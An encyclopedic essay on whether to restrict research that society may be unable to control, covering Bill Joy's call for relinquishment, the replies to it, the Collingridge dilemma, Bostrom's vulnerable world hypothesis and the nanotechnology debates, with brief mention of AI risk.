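# Should research proceed where society may be unable to control the results? Genetics, cloning, nanotechnology and intelligent machines

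## Where does the question come from?

Some scientific research could produce things that nobody can recall, contain or govern once they exist. Much of this research could also lead to cures, cheaper goods or better understanding. The ethics of science has long included the questions of whether such research should go ahead, within what limits, and who should decide. Since the atomic bomb, these have also been practical questions for governments.

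Genetics, cloning, nanotechnology and intelligent machines each raise the question. Geneticists can give a pathogen new or stronger properties (gain-of-function research), and in July 2026 the US government prohibited federal funding for the kinds it considers dangerous, according to the National Institutes of Health notice *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The cloning technique that produced Dolly the sheep might one day produce a child with the same nuclear genome as a living person, and no later law could undo the birth. Nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, raises the prospect of a microscopic machine that endlessly builds copies of itself from whatever is around it. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues against pursuing either AI that matches the full range of human abilities or superintelligence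 (AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks), and for keeping AI as a set of useful tools.

The best-known modern statement of the question, covering all of these fields, is Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an essay in the April issue of Wired magazine. Joy argued that people should give up some research altogether. People listened largely because he was co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems and had written an early version of the Unix operating system as a graduate student. Earlier warnings of this sort had typically come from social critics or from scientists outside the mainstream, as Markoff (2000) pointed out in the New York Times. Six months before the essay, Joy had described the same dangers in a short talk, later published as *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (Joy, 2000), but had asked only for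 a discussion of what people want to become.

### Joy's argument

Joy's case begins with self-replication. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, an engineered organism multiplies, as would a robot that builds robots, so the harm from an accident in a single laboratory has no obvious limit. Joy thought this held for genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (he called the three "GNR" and counted intelligent machines under robotics). In genetics he feared a designed plague that kills selectively. In nanotechnology he feared what specialists called "gray goo", and quoted the engineer Eric Drexler, who had imagined artificial bacteria tough enough to spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days. Once one intelligent robot existed, Joy wrote, it would be a small step to a robot species that made evolved copies of itself.

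Nuclear weapons, at least for a time, required both rare raw materials and closely held information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to be large. Governments could therefore monitor such projects and restrict access to what they needed. Joy believed that the new technologies would need no large facilities or rare materials, only knowledge, which anyone can copy. He coined the phrase "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" for the result. If he was right, the power to do enormous harm passes from states to small groups and even individuals. Joy said it was lucky that Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who killed three people with bombs over 17 years, had trained as a mathematician and not as a molecular biologist.

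Commerce makes restraint harder still. Government laboratories had developed most of the weapons of the 20th century, but GNR was being developed by companies, which could make money at each stage and had no profit in publicising the dangers. Progress came as a series of small advances, each sensible by itself. The last step to a self-replicating machine might be small and sudden, unlike the large and difficult last step to the atomic bomb. Joy also doubted that people stop once their reason for starting has gone. The Manhattan Project physicists built the bomb because they feared Hitler would get one, and they carried on after Germany surrendered, mostly out of momentum, he thought.

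Joy considered two ways out and rejected both. Emigration into space would abandon most of humanity, and the danger would probably follow the emigrants. Defensive shields, such as the artificial immune system that Drexler had proposed for the biosphere, might attack what they were meant to protect, and developing them would be about as risky as the threat they guarded against. That left relinquishment, which means deliberately giving up a line of research or technology because it is too dangerous. Joy described it as "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

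Joy's precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons unilaterally, which the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 followed. By Joy's account, the United States reasoned that such weapons take enormous effort to create but very little to duplicate, so a country that invents them arms its enemies. This is the most persuasive part of the essay, because when something is hard to invent but easy to copy, restraint by the few who can invent it protects everyone from the many who could copy it. But the argument fits poorly with his claim that GNR will not need large facilities. If a small group can also do the inventing, restraint at the big laboratories gains some time and perhaps not much else.

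Joy acknowledged that enforcement would be difficult. Inspectors would have to check commercial laboratories and computer networks on an unprecedented scale, companies would resist to protect their secrets, and scientists would need something like a Hippocratic oath and the courage to report colleagues. His rule of thumb was that verification is as hard as telling the forbidden activity from the legitimate one. In a telephone interview with Markoff the same month, he doubted that anyone could rein in development in the commercial world, where his own essay located the problem.

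### The replies

Some critics saw little to worry about. The computer scientist Michael Dertouzos objected that faster chips would not by themselves become smarter, let alone copy themselves, a view that Kurzweil (2001), in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, called shortsighted. Others thought Joy had overlooked how society affects technology. Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, recalled that enthusiasts in the 1950s had expected a small nuclear plant in every home. Protesters, regulators, treaties and frightened people living near reactors then drastically slowed the industry. Genetically modified food was meeting similar resistance when they wrote. Consumers were boycotting it, and the seed company Monsanto had suspended its research on sterile seeds.

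That is a fair answer to Joy's line that the new century had "no plan, no control, no brakes", but it covers fewer cases than it seems to. Boycotts work on firms that want to sell something, and licensing boards on plants the size of a reactor. Neither can do much to stop a person who wants a pathogen and can make it in a small laboratory.

The replies to Joy that have lasted came from people who took the danger seriously but rejected his proposal to give up whole fields of research. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, wrote in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000) that he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought the technologies impossible. But he objected to abandoning entire fields. He argued that nanotechnology could not be closed down as a single field, because it results from components shrinking in every branch of technology, through countless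 projects with different aims. Halting biotechnology would mean telling cancer patients that work on all bioengineered treatments had ended because someone might one day misuse the same techniques. He also argued that any country or company that held back would commit "economic suicide", and that the work would continue underground, where only the least responsible people would have the expertise.

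Kurzweil did accept relinquishment if it was "fine-grained". His main example was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, the nanotechnology organisation Drexler founded, against building physical devices able to replicate in a natural environment. Another was the "broadcast architecture" of the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle. A replicator of this design doesn't store its own instructions and has to fetch them from a secure central server, so whoever runs the server can stop replication. Ordinary organisms can't be stopped this way because they carry their genomes with them.

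Kurzweil's case needs more support in two places. He borrowed Kaczynski's claim that nobody can keep the good parts of technology and discard the bad, but a fine-grained rule works only if people can separate at least some of the bad parts. He also took comfort from computer viruses, whose damage he put at less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit of computers and networks. But programmers learned to defend against viruses through many attacks that everyone survived. Kurzweil replied that people would respond far more vigorously to a lethal replicator. No doubt they would, but that helps only if the first one leaves them time to respond.

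The philosopher Max More was harsher. He ran the Extropy Institute, a group devoted to extending human life and abilities through technology, and in its reply, *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he called relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling". He argued that six billion people would never agree to forgo such large benefits, including military ones, and that states had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are comparatively easy to detect. He thought partial relinquishment would be worse than none, because responsible people would give up the power and everyone else would keep it. In a press release, *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy* (2000), he wrote that holding back would "shift power into dangerous hands".

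More compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's Wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible loss from disbelief is infinite. The comparison is a good one. If relinquishment greatly lowers the chance of extinction and sacrifices little, it is plainly the right choice. More denied both conditions. He put the chance of worldwide relinquishment succeeding at practically zero, and he counted against it all the people who would go on dying of diseases that the new technologies could treat. If he was right that a partial halt raises the danger, then the worse extinction would be, the stronger the case against Joy. He also raised an objection that no fact could settle. Even if relinquishment did improve the odds of survival, he would not necessarily choose it, because he valued the search for knowledge and the overcoming of human limits above mere survival.

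In 2000, the charge that relinquishment would need a tyranny to enforce it came mostly from people other than Kurzweil. It recurs in *Rants & Raves* (2000), the July letters page of Wired. Gregory Stock of the UCLA School of Medicine thought that only "an intrusive totalitarian solution" could seriously delay the technologies. John Gilmore, co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, predicted a worldwide police state that would work about as well as the drug war. Kurzweil (2003), in *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, told a committee of Congress that giving up nanotechnology would mean giving up essentially all technology and would require a "totalitarian scenario". His own programme in 2000, however, had included regulators and computer-assisted surveillance by the police.

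Some of this controversy came from a misunderstanding that Joy did little to prevent. In his criticism of Joy, More attacked the idea of giving up genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) entirely. Joy had written of "certain" GNR technologies and "certain" knowledge, but he never specified which ones. He said that people would first have to agree on what they wanted before they could know what to give up. In *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, an interview for Wired (Reiss, 2003), Joy stood by everything in the essay and said he was holding back a book of remedies because they did not satisfy him.

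### What the argument needs

Joy's dates (machines with human-level computing power by 2030, molecular assemblers perhaps by 2020) matter less to his argument than the following claims, and it seems to need all of them:

- Some research leads to harms that spread by themselves, faster than anyone can build a defence.
- The people who would have to stop are few enough to reach. This is true if invention is hard and only copying is easy.
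- Others will not simply do the work instead, or will do it so much later that the delay is worth having.
- Someone can tell the dangerous work from the rest, well enough to write a rule and check that people keep it.
- The danger avoided outweighs the cures and wealth forgone, although nobody can measure the danger. Joy relied on other people's guesses: the philosopher John Leslie's figure of at least 30 percent for human extinction, and Kurzweil's "better than even chance of making it through".
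- Some person or body has the standing to decide, and can enforce the decision without becoming a worse threat.

The claims about control, rivals and rules can be tested against experience with pathogens, embryos and AI since 2000. How much risk a cure is worth, and who may impose that risk on whom, depend on ethics and politics as much as on evidence.

### What people can stop, and by what means

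Kurzweil said that he and Joy differed, if at all, over the "granularity" of relinquishment, a word that covers at least four different things a person or government might stop.

Restraint can apply to asking a question at all, for example which genetic changes would let an animal virus spread among people. This is the most sweeping kind of restraint, and Joy's talk of limiting the pursuit of knowledge suggests it. A narrower rule leaves the question open but forbids a method of answering it, such as putting those changes into a live virus. The American policy of 2026 on gain-of-function research is mainly a rule of this kind. A rule can also leave questions and most methods alone and forbid making a particular thing, as the Foresight guideline did with free-living replicators. Finally, a rule can restrict only deployment. By the time of Joy's essay, the US Department of Agriculture had approved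 about 50 genetically engineered crops for unlimited release. It could have allowed the same plants in greenhouses and kept them out of the fields.

Stopping research at a later stage preserves more of its knowledge and benefits. For most technologies, that favours waiting until deployment. But something that replicates could escape from a laboratory by accident, so making it may carry much the same risk as deploying it. Publication is a further complication because it makes a finished result available to everyone at once. Joy and Kurzweil agreed about one such case, and in 2005 they wrote a joint editorial against the decision to publish the genome of the virus that caused the 1918 influenza pandemic.

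The means of stopping research differ in force. A moratorium is an agreed halt for a set time or until stated conditions are met, usually without legal force. Molecular biologists adopted one on some recombinant DNA experiments before their 1975 meeting at Asilomar, and by 2003 some groups wanted one on all nanotechnology research, as Representative Nick Smith complained at a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives. A ban is a legal prohibition with penalties. A funding prohibition is weaker, since refusing public money does not by itself make work funded another way illegal. Officials blur the last two terms. The NIH notice, for example, uses "banning federal support" for a funding prohibition.

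By 2003 Joy had moved towards self-regulation, in which a scientific field or an industry sets and enforces its own rules. He told Reiss that year that centralised government strategies do not work and that scientific communities "have to police themselves".

Dual-use research, whose results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, is a problem for all of these instruments. The 2026 policy replaced a 2024 American policy for overseeing such work, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a page from ASPR, the preparedness office of the US health department. Joy's rule of thumb about verification applies fully here, because the forbidden experiment and the legitimate one may use the same equipment and staff. The World Health Organization warned in *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) that many researchers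 may not fully recognise when their own work has dual-use potential.

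## What puts a technology beyond society's control?

People call a technology uncontrollable for different reasons, and a rule that addresses one may do nothing about another. Most of the worry comes from five properties.

Some technologies are hard to control because they copy themselves. Laws on poisons and explosives usually limit how much a person may hold, which works because these substances don't multiply. Viruses do, and an outbreak can begin with an amount too small to weigh, so a limit on quantity offers little protection.

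Some effects are irreversible even when nothing replicates. Chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer, do not multiply, but nobody could collect them from the upper atmosphere. Governments phased them out under the Montreal Protocol and then had to wait for the layer to recover, but waiting does not help once a recipe for a weapon has been published.

A technology can also escape control by becoming cheap enough for many people to use. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), counted nine states with nuclear weapons and attributed the small number partly to treaties and partly to luck. A bomb happens to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are hard to make.

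Technology can develop faster than governments can make rules for it, which writers on technology policy call the "pacing problem". Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) attributes it partly to citizens, who adopt new tools quickly and soon expect better ones, and partly to governments, which have become worse at adapting. If so, a legislature could narrow the gap by working faster, but it can't change how fast a virus replicates.

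Finally, a technology may behave in ways its makers did not predict. In 1954 American scientists calculated that a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo would yield 6 megatons, or 8 at most. They had assumed that only one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute to the reaction. Both did, and the yield was 15 megatons. Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

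Castle Bravo had little in common with the disasters Joy feared, because a single government ran the test, hardly anyone else could have built the bomb, and the bomb could not copy itself. Joy was concerned with technologies that are both cheap and self-replicating, a combination much more dangerous than either property alone. If a technology is cheap, somebody will eventually misuse it, and if it also replicates, one misuse may be enough to cause a disaster.

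### The Collingridge dilemma

*The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British historian of science David Collingridge, centres on two of these properties, irreversibility and unpredictability. Collingridge argued that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about them and can still change the technology. Usually only one of these conditions holds. A young technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its social effects to justify changing it. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

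Collingridge's own example was the motor car (Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). In 1908 people could easily have changed the car's design and use, but they could not foresee smog, the effects of lead in petrol, or how cars would rearrange social life. By the late 20th century everyone could see these effects, but changing course had become very difficult.

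People in 1908 did see harm in cars, but they missed the larger harms. In a House of Lords debate that July, one speaker said that everyone complained of the dust and that motorists admitted it (Hansard, 1908). A Royal Commission had already suggested altering the cars, treating the road surface and regulating speed, which were all sensible ideas.

Collingridge used the term "entrenchment" for the difficulty of changing a technology once it is established. Other technologies come to depend on it, so changing it means changing them as well. Genus and Stirling describe a related problem that he found in energy planning, the "hedging circle". Planners expect demand to grow and build large power stations to avoid a shortage. Consumers get used to the plentiful supply and use more. The forecast then looks correct, and planners go on believing that the only serious mistake would be to build too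 little.

Collingridge proposed choosing technologies that are easy to correct, a quality he called corrigibility, because he thought better forecasting could not solve the problem. A decision is corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and then undo its effects at small cost. In practice this favours many small units over a few huge ones, low fixed costs, and keeping several technical options open at once. Long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on special infrastructure are warning signs, and Collingridge found them in nuclear power, the space shuttle, large irrigation schemes and system-built tower blocks. He accepted that flexibility costs money, since small units forgo economies of scale, but he thought people should avoid any decision they cannot take in small steps. Releasing a self-replicating organism is a very clear example of such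 a decision.

Croy objected that nobody can follow this advice without the forecasts that Collingridge had ruled out. Corrigibility costs money, and how much a developer should spend on it depends on how likely and how severe the mistakes will be. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars. The mistakes might also turn out to be trivial, and a less flexible route may be reasonable when a problem is urgent, as with the search for an AIDS treatment. Croy held that prediction is a matter of degree, since someone judging the electric car in 1990 knew far more than someone judging the petrol car in 1908. He therefore asked only that some of the options under development be corrigible.

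This is a good objection for ordinary technologies, but it has less force for the research Joy worried about. An engineer doesn't need to forecast what society will do to know that a design replicates or that nobody could recall it. Collingridge himself held that people can judge a system's flexibility without knowing how it will interact with its surroundings. That claim seems too strong for cars but about right for a modified virus.

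The record since 1980 is also better than the dilemma predicts. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains why by separating how much people know about a risk from how well they can control it. A new technology often does familiar kinds of harm, such as producing smoke or toxic waste, so regulators understand the danger even if they do not understand the technology. Nuclear power, which Collingridge saw as the clearest case of his dilemma, proved controllable for a different reason. Its accidents are hard to predict, but a few competent organisations run the reactors, and almost everybody agrees that they need strict safeguards. The article puts the projected deaths from Chernobyl at about 4,000, compared with an estimated 13,200 deaths from coal-fired power in the United States in 2010 alone.

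Control has been slowest and most contentious when scientists discovered that something already widely used caused harm in a previously unknown way, as with chlorofluorocarbons. The article also predicts trouble controlling loosely defined technologies, including cloning, artificial intelligence and nanotechnology. Each of these names covers many activities with different risks, so a rule based on the name restricts harmless work and misses dangerous work.

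Dangerous research is an odd case in this scheme. Knowledge is at its poorest because the experiment may be the first time anyone has disturbed some natural process, but control is unusually strong because governments fund much of the work and the researchers form small, well-connected groups. Scientists assessed the early recombinant DNA experiments before they went ahead, and later did the same when people feared that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. No catastrophe followed, though according to the article this could be due to good management or luck. Control also weakens once the same work becomes possible outside funded laboratories, the situation that interested Bostrom.

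### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck. It can't put a ball back once it has drawn it.

To illustrate a black ball, he imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard, who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Szilard would want his colleagues to keep quiet, but he could hardly persuade them without telling them why. Even if he convinced the government to close every physics department, the expelled students would wonder what the secret was, and some would work it out. Scientists abroad would find it independently. Banning the materials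 would be no easier, because glass and metal are everywhere.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people have a wide range of motives. A few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

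Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which the world could be vulnerable:

- In Type 1, mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual is enough to bring it about. The imagined bomb of glass and metal is an example.
- In Type 2a, a few powerful actors gain a strong incentive to cause destruction. If submarines had been easy to track, for instance, each superpower might have feared losing its missiles and struck first.
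- In Type 2b, a great many people each have an incentive to do a little damage, which adds up to devastation. Bostrom imagines a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the real one.
- In Type 0, a technology carries a hidden risk, and well-coordinated people who sincerely expect it to be worthwhile devastate civilisation by accident.

Type 1 is an extreme case of cheap spread, and Type 0 is a case of unpredictability. Types 2a and 2b concern incentives, which the five properties leave out. In a Type 2a world, the owners of the weapons might use them even if the weapons were few, well understood and fully under their control.

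Bostrom rejects a general halt to invention as a way to avoid a black ball, because he thinks it is unrealistic and would be so harmful that it would itself amount to an existential catastrophe. He favours giving up some particularly dangerous work, such as laser methods of enriching uranium, which would make bombs easier to build and at best make nuclear energy slightly cheaper. He also proposes "differential technological development", slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This can help even if people will eventually invent everything, because a vaccine does much more good if it arrives before the disease.

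Making people less destructive would do little to reduce the Type 1 risk. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual, the people willing to cause mass destruction, would cut the risk by perhaps 5 or 10 percent. The effect is small because nobody knows how many such people a future weapon would require. If the number is about equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale spanning three to six powers of ten, then when the residual is halved, it shrinks by only 0.3 of a power of ten, or 5 to 10 percent of that range.

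The remaining options are policing and world governance. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the feed and alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output. The capacity for such surveillance might have to exist before anyone discovers the danger, because the warning could be as short as hours or days. The scheme would also need an authority able to compel states, because a single state that refused to join could put everyone at risk.

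Bostrom does not say that the world should build this. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He presents the need for surveillance as one consideration among several and says almost nothing about the opposing arguments because they are well known, but those arguments decide the matter. He concedes that a surveillance system built for emergencies would risk "turnkey totalitarianism", and that a world government, once captured by a bad ideology, might never allow an alternative. His definition of technology also includes institutional designs, so universal surveillance under a single authority could itself be a black ball.

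The tags also seem unlikely to work. An officer watching a laboratory has to recognise a dangerous experiment, and few people can when the discovery is new. Domestic surveillance does little to prevent a first strike by a state, and Bostrom thinks it could even make conflicts between states worse. Constant monitoring might also radicalise some of the people it was meant to deter.

The image of a blind draw from an urn suggests that nobody can tell what is coming, but researchers usually have some idea of what they are looking for. Bostrom accepts this and suggests that the balls might have textures that hint at their colours. The more informative the hints, the less need there is for universal surveillance. He attributes the absence of black balls so far to luck, but the record would look the same if they were very rare. We cannot tell from the record which explanation is right, because a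 civilisation that had drawn a black ball would not have survived to count.

The paper is more convincing about research than about policing. If the only general protection against a Type 1 discovery is to watch everyone all the time, then avoiding or delaying the discovery is worth considerable sacrifice. The first steps Bostrom proposes are modest: background checks in some laboratories, better tracking of materials, and DNA synthesis provided by a few closely monitored companies instead of done on machines that anyone can buy. These steps depend on people guessing correctly where the danger lies.

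### Nanotechnology as a test of foresight

Nanotechnology is a good test of such guesses, because its best-known advocate, Eric Drexler, described the danger long before anyone could build what he feared. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he imagined "assemblers", devices that would build almost anything by holding reactive molecules in exactly the right position. Baum (2003), in *Nanotechnology*, a feature for Chemical & Engineering News, summarised the promise as manufacturing without pollution, near-immortality and the settlement of the solar system. But an assembler able to build anything could also copy itself, and if the copies escaped, the result would be the "grey goo" that alarmed Joy. Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, preferred the name "global ecophagy", meaning the eating of the whole environment.

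Drexler did not want to stop the research. He thought that assemblers were inevitable and that society should prepare for them.

The main scientific challenge came from Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, a family of carbon molecules. In Scientific American in 2001 he argued that assemblers were physically impossible. A tool that controlled every atom in a reaction would need many tiny "fingers", he wrote, and because the fingers would be made of atoms too, they would be too fat to fit into the space. They would also be too sticky to release the atoms they held.

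Drexler replied in an open letter, which Chemical & Engineering News published with three more letters in December 2003. He wrote that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes work without them, as do ribosomes, the structures in cells that build proteins. He argued that a machine only has to bring the right molecules together in the right position, and their atoms will stay bonded to their neighbours.

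Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he objected that enzymes work in water. He argued that a machine that relied on them could not make steel, copper or a silicon crystal, and that a machine that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that nobody had. Drexler answered that he had in mind a factory with conveyors, computers and positioning devices, without enzymes or roaming robots, and that controlling the position of molecules would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, and he expected very few reactions to work reliably this way.

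Drexler was right that he had not proposed the fingers Smalley criticised in his first argument. Smalley's second argument was better, because he asked for a working chemistry and Drexler offered theory, computer models and a plan for a long engineering programme. Neither had an experiment that could settle the matter.

Both Smalley and Drexler wanted the research to go ahead. Smalley feared that talk of disaster would undermine public support for nanotechnology. Drexler thought the danger of abuse made it imperative for the United States and its allies to pursue research vigorously, and that failing to develop molecular manufacturing would amount to "unilateral disarmament". Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, sided with Drexler and predicted that by the 2020s molecular assembly would be helping to overcome poverty and disease.

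The quarrel affected what governments chose to study. The American nanotechnology bill of 2003 had a provision for a study of molecular manufacturing, which was changed to a study of "molecular self-assembly". That term usually refers to a different subject, molecules that arrange themselves without a machine. Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT* reports that Mark Modzelewski of the industry group explained the change by saying that neither scientists nor Congress had any interest in Drexler's "futuristic sci-fi notions".

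### From grey goo to particles

The best-known call for a halt came from the ETC Group, a campaigning organisation that had previously concentrated on biotechnology and genetically engineered crops. In January 2003 it published a report, *The Big Down*, to start a public debate about matter engineered at the scale of atoms. In a press release about the report, it asked governments for an immediate moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials and for a worldwide process to evaluate their effects on health, society and the environment.

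The report went further on molecular manufacturing, which it said "must not proceed -- even in the laboratory" without broad public understanding and assessment. Reason magazine's *The Smaller the Better* quotes the passage to attack it, complaining that ETC's Pat Mooney wanted to delay technologies even though he believed they could end hunger and disease.

One request concerned products that companies were already making, and the other concerned a machine that nobody knew how to build. By April the group was relying mainly on the request about existing products. ETC Group's *Size Matters!* (2003) pointed out that companies were scaling up production of nanoparticles and carbon nanotubes, apparently without any government rules in Europe or North America to protect workers and consumers. But two weeks later ETC Group (2003) still wrote that molecular manufacturing appeared "more likely and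 closer at hand".

Drexler himself withdrew the grey goo scenario as a practical concern in 2004. He and Chris Phoenix argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that factories which do not replicate themselves would be simpler and more efficient, so nobody would have a reason to do the difficult work of building a runaway replicator. That June, in the newspaper article *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) called the scenario "an obsolete distraction". He wished he had spoken earlier of a factory the size of a desktop printer and had chosen a duller name than grey goo.

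Drexler still held that physical law permits runaway replication. His argument from incentives covers only people who want to manufacture things, not somebody who wants a weapon or Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. Drexler seems to have known this, since the duller name he suggested was "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication". He now thought the main danger was what people would choose to do with powerful technology while competing with each other.

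The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology as a whole. Their July 2004 report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies: opportunities and uncertainties*, found no support in the scientific literature for self-replicating nanomachines and no case for a moratorium. The academies were much more concerned about loose nanoparticles and nanotubes. A substance can be more toxic as very small particles than in bulk, partly because small particles have more surface for their weight. The academies recommended that regulators treat such particles as new chemicals and that industry avoid releasing them into the environment, as far as possible, until more was known. In 2009, Responsible Nano Forum's *A beacon or just a landmark?* collected reflections on the report.

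The European Union's 2009 cosmetics regulation requires companies to mark nanomaterials on the label. Since 2020, the EU's chemicals law has also required specific safety data on the nanoscale forms of a substance. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency adopted a rule in 2017 that made companies report what they knew about the nanoscale materials they produced. These rules all extend existing law on chemicals and consumer products, and none deals with self-replication.

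As of late 2026, no laboratory is known to have built a general-purpose molecular assembler, let alone one that can copy itself. Researchers have moved single atoms with scanning probes for more than three decades, but slowly and under laboratory conditions. In 2017 chemists at the University of Manchester reported a molecule with an arm that carries a chemical between two reactive sites and can be set to make any of four products. The device works in solution, and it resembles the early stage of the route Drexler described in 2003, in which simple machines working in liquid would help to build better ones, but it is still very far from a desktop factory.

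### Was the fear mistaken?

Nobody has shown that grey goo is impossible, but the fear of it was premature. Forty years after Drexler's book, there are still no assemblers for a law to regulate. The fear also focused on the wrong hazard, at least for the period in which governments had to act, because the nanotechnology that reached the shops consisted of particles in products such as sunscreen. The dust of 1908 misled people because it was so visible, and grey goo also misled them, although it didn't exist.

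Drexler thought the forecast had polarised the debate and led scientists who wanted to protect their own unrelated work to make false denials. ETC's proposed halt to molecular manufacturing would have disrupted little work in 2003, since hardly anybody was doing it. Its proposed moratorium on nanomaterials would have stopped real products, and the evidence for it was mostly a lack of testing, which was a good reason to require tests but a weaker reason to stop production everywhere.

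Warnings about self-replication need attention now. Grey goo became a less important concern largely because engineers found that a molecular factory did not need to replicate itself. Virologists cannot avoid replication in this way, because a virus must replicate to cause an epidemic, and its ability to spread is often what they are studying.

Joy relied on Drexler's account, and Joy's forecasts have had mixed results. His date of 2020 for assemblers was wrong. His date of 2030 for human-level computing power looks much better, since by 2026 general-purpose AI models were doing a great deal of reasoning and programming that only trained people could do in 2000. But he expected the power to come from molecular electronics, and it came from very large numbers of silicon chips. No self-reproducing robot species exists, and nobody is known to have released a designed plague of the kind he feared.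 He gave no date for such a plague, and its absence is little evidence of whether somebody could release one.

Joy's claim that the new technologies would need no large facilities has proved least accurate for AI, the field in which his predicted dates were most accurate. Only a few organisations can afford the chips and electricity to train the most capable AI models, and governments can find the data centres they use much more easily than a small laboratory. But once a company has published a model's files, anyone with suitable hardware can copy and run them, and the company cannot get them back.

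The fields differ considerably on the five properties. The ratings for assemblers and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules that all known life uses) are guesses, because neither exists yet.

| Field | Copies itself | Irreversible | Cheap for many people | Outruns rules | Hard to predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetics (engineered crops, edited embryos) | Partly, through breeding | Largely | Partly | Partly | Partly |
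| Reproductive cloning | No | Yes, once a child is born | No | Partly | Partly |
| Nanotechnology: particles | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Nanotechnology: assemblers | Only if designed to | Yes, if they replicate in the wild | Unknown | Not yet | Yes |
| Intelligent machines | Partly, as software | Yes, once files are public | To run, but not to train | Yes | Yes |
| Enhanced pathogens | Yes | Yes, once they spread | Partly | Partly | Yes |
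| Mirror life | Yes | Probably | Not yet | Not yet | Yes |

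## Does freedom of research cover dangerous research?

Many scientists believe they have a right to choose what they research, and any rule against making enhanced pathogens or mirror life would restrict that choice. This claim became prominent in the 1970s during the debate over recombinant DNA, a technique for joining DNA from different species and multiplying it in bacteria. At the University of Michigan, supporters of the work signed petitions for full and unqualified freedom for scientists to pursue any inquiry they chose.

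Hardly anyone thinks freedom of research is unlimited once they consider examples. The philosopher Philip Kitcher notes that even the strongest believers in free inquiry would rule out some methods, because they remember the Nazi doctors and the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left black men with syphilis untreated. The rights of the people in an experiment already limit research, but it is less clear how far risks to people outside it should.

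### The case for free inquiry

Part of the case for free research is that knowledge is worth having whether or not anyone uses it. *Experiments of Concern* (2008) treats both understanding nature and the freedom to seek that understanding as good in themselves. *Open science and human genetic data* adds that scientists find fulfilment in following their calling. But people don't normally accept one person's fulfilment as a reason to put other people's lives at serious risk, so the case has to rest mainly on how free research benefits everyone else.

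Much of what research leads to is hard to foresee. In the 1960s, few people would have guessed that research on certain bacterial enzymes would provide the tools for cutting and joining DNA that biotechnology came to depend on. A censor who judged that research by its likely uses would have seen no reason to protect it. In *Adopting Safe-by-Design in Science and Engineering Academia*, an interview study, one academic objected to letting safety problems that might arise much later restrict a chemist's search through many possible molecules.

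Political control of science also has a bad record. Under Stalin, the Soviet state backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and biologists who disagreed with him lost their posts and in some cases their lives. Lysenko's theories were wrong, and they harmed Soviet farming and biology.

Free discussion can also expose dangers. Molecular biologists themselves first called for restraint on recombinant DNA research in 1974. The calculations for the Castle Bravo bomb were secret, and few people outside the weapons laboratories could have noticed the mistake about lithium. These cases strongly support letting scientists speak, but they give weaker support for letting them do every experiment. A government could publish a list of forbidden experiments and leave everyone free to criticize it.

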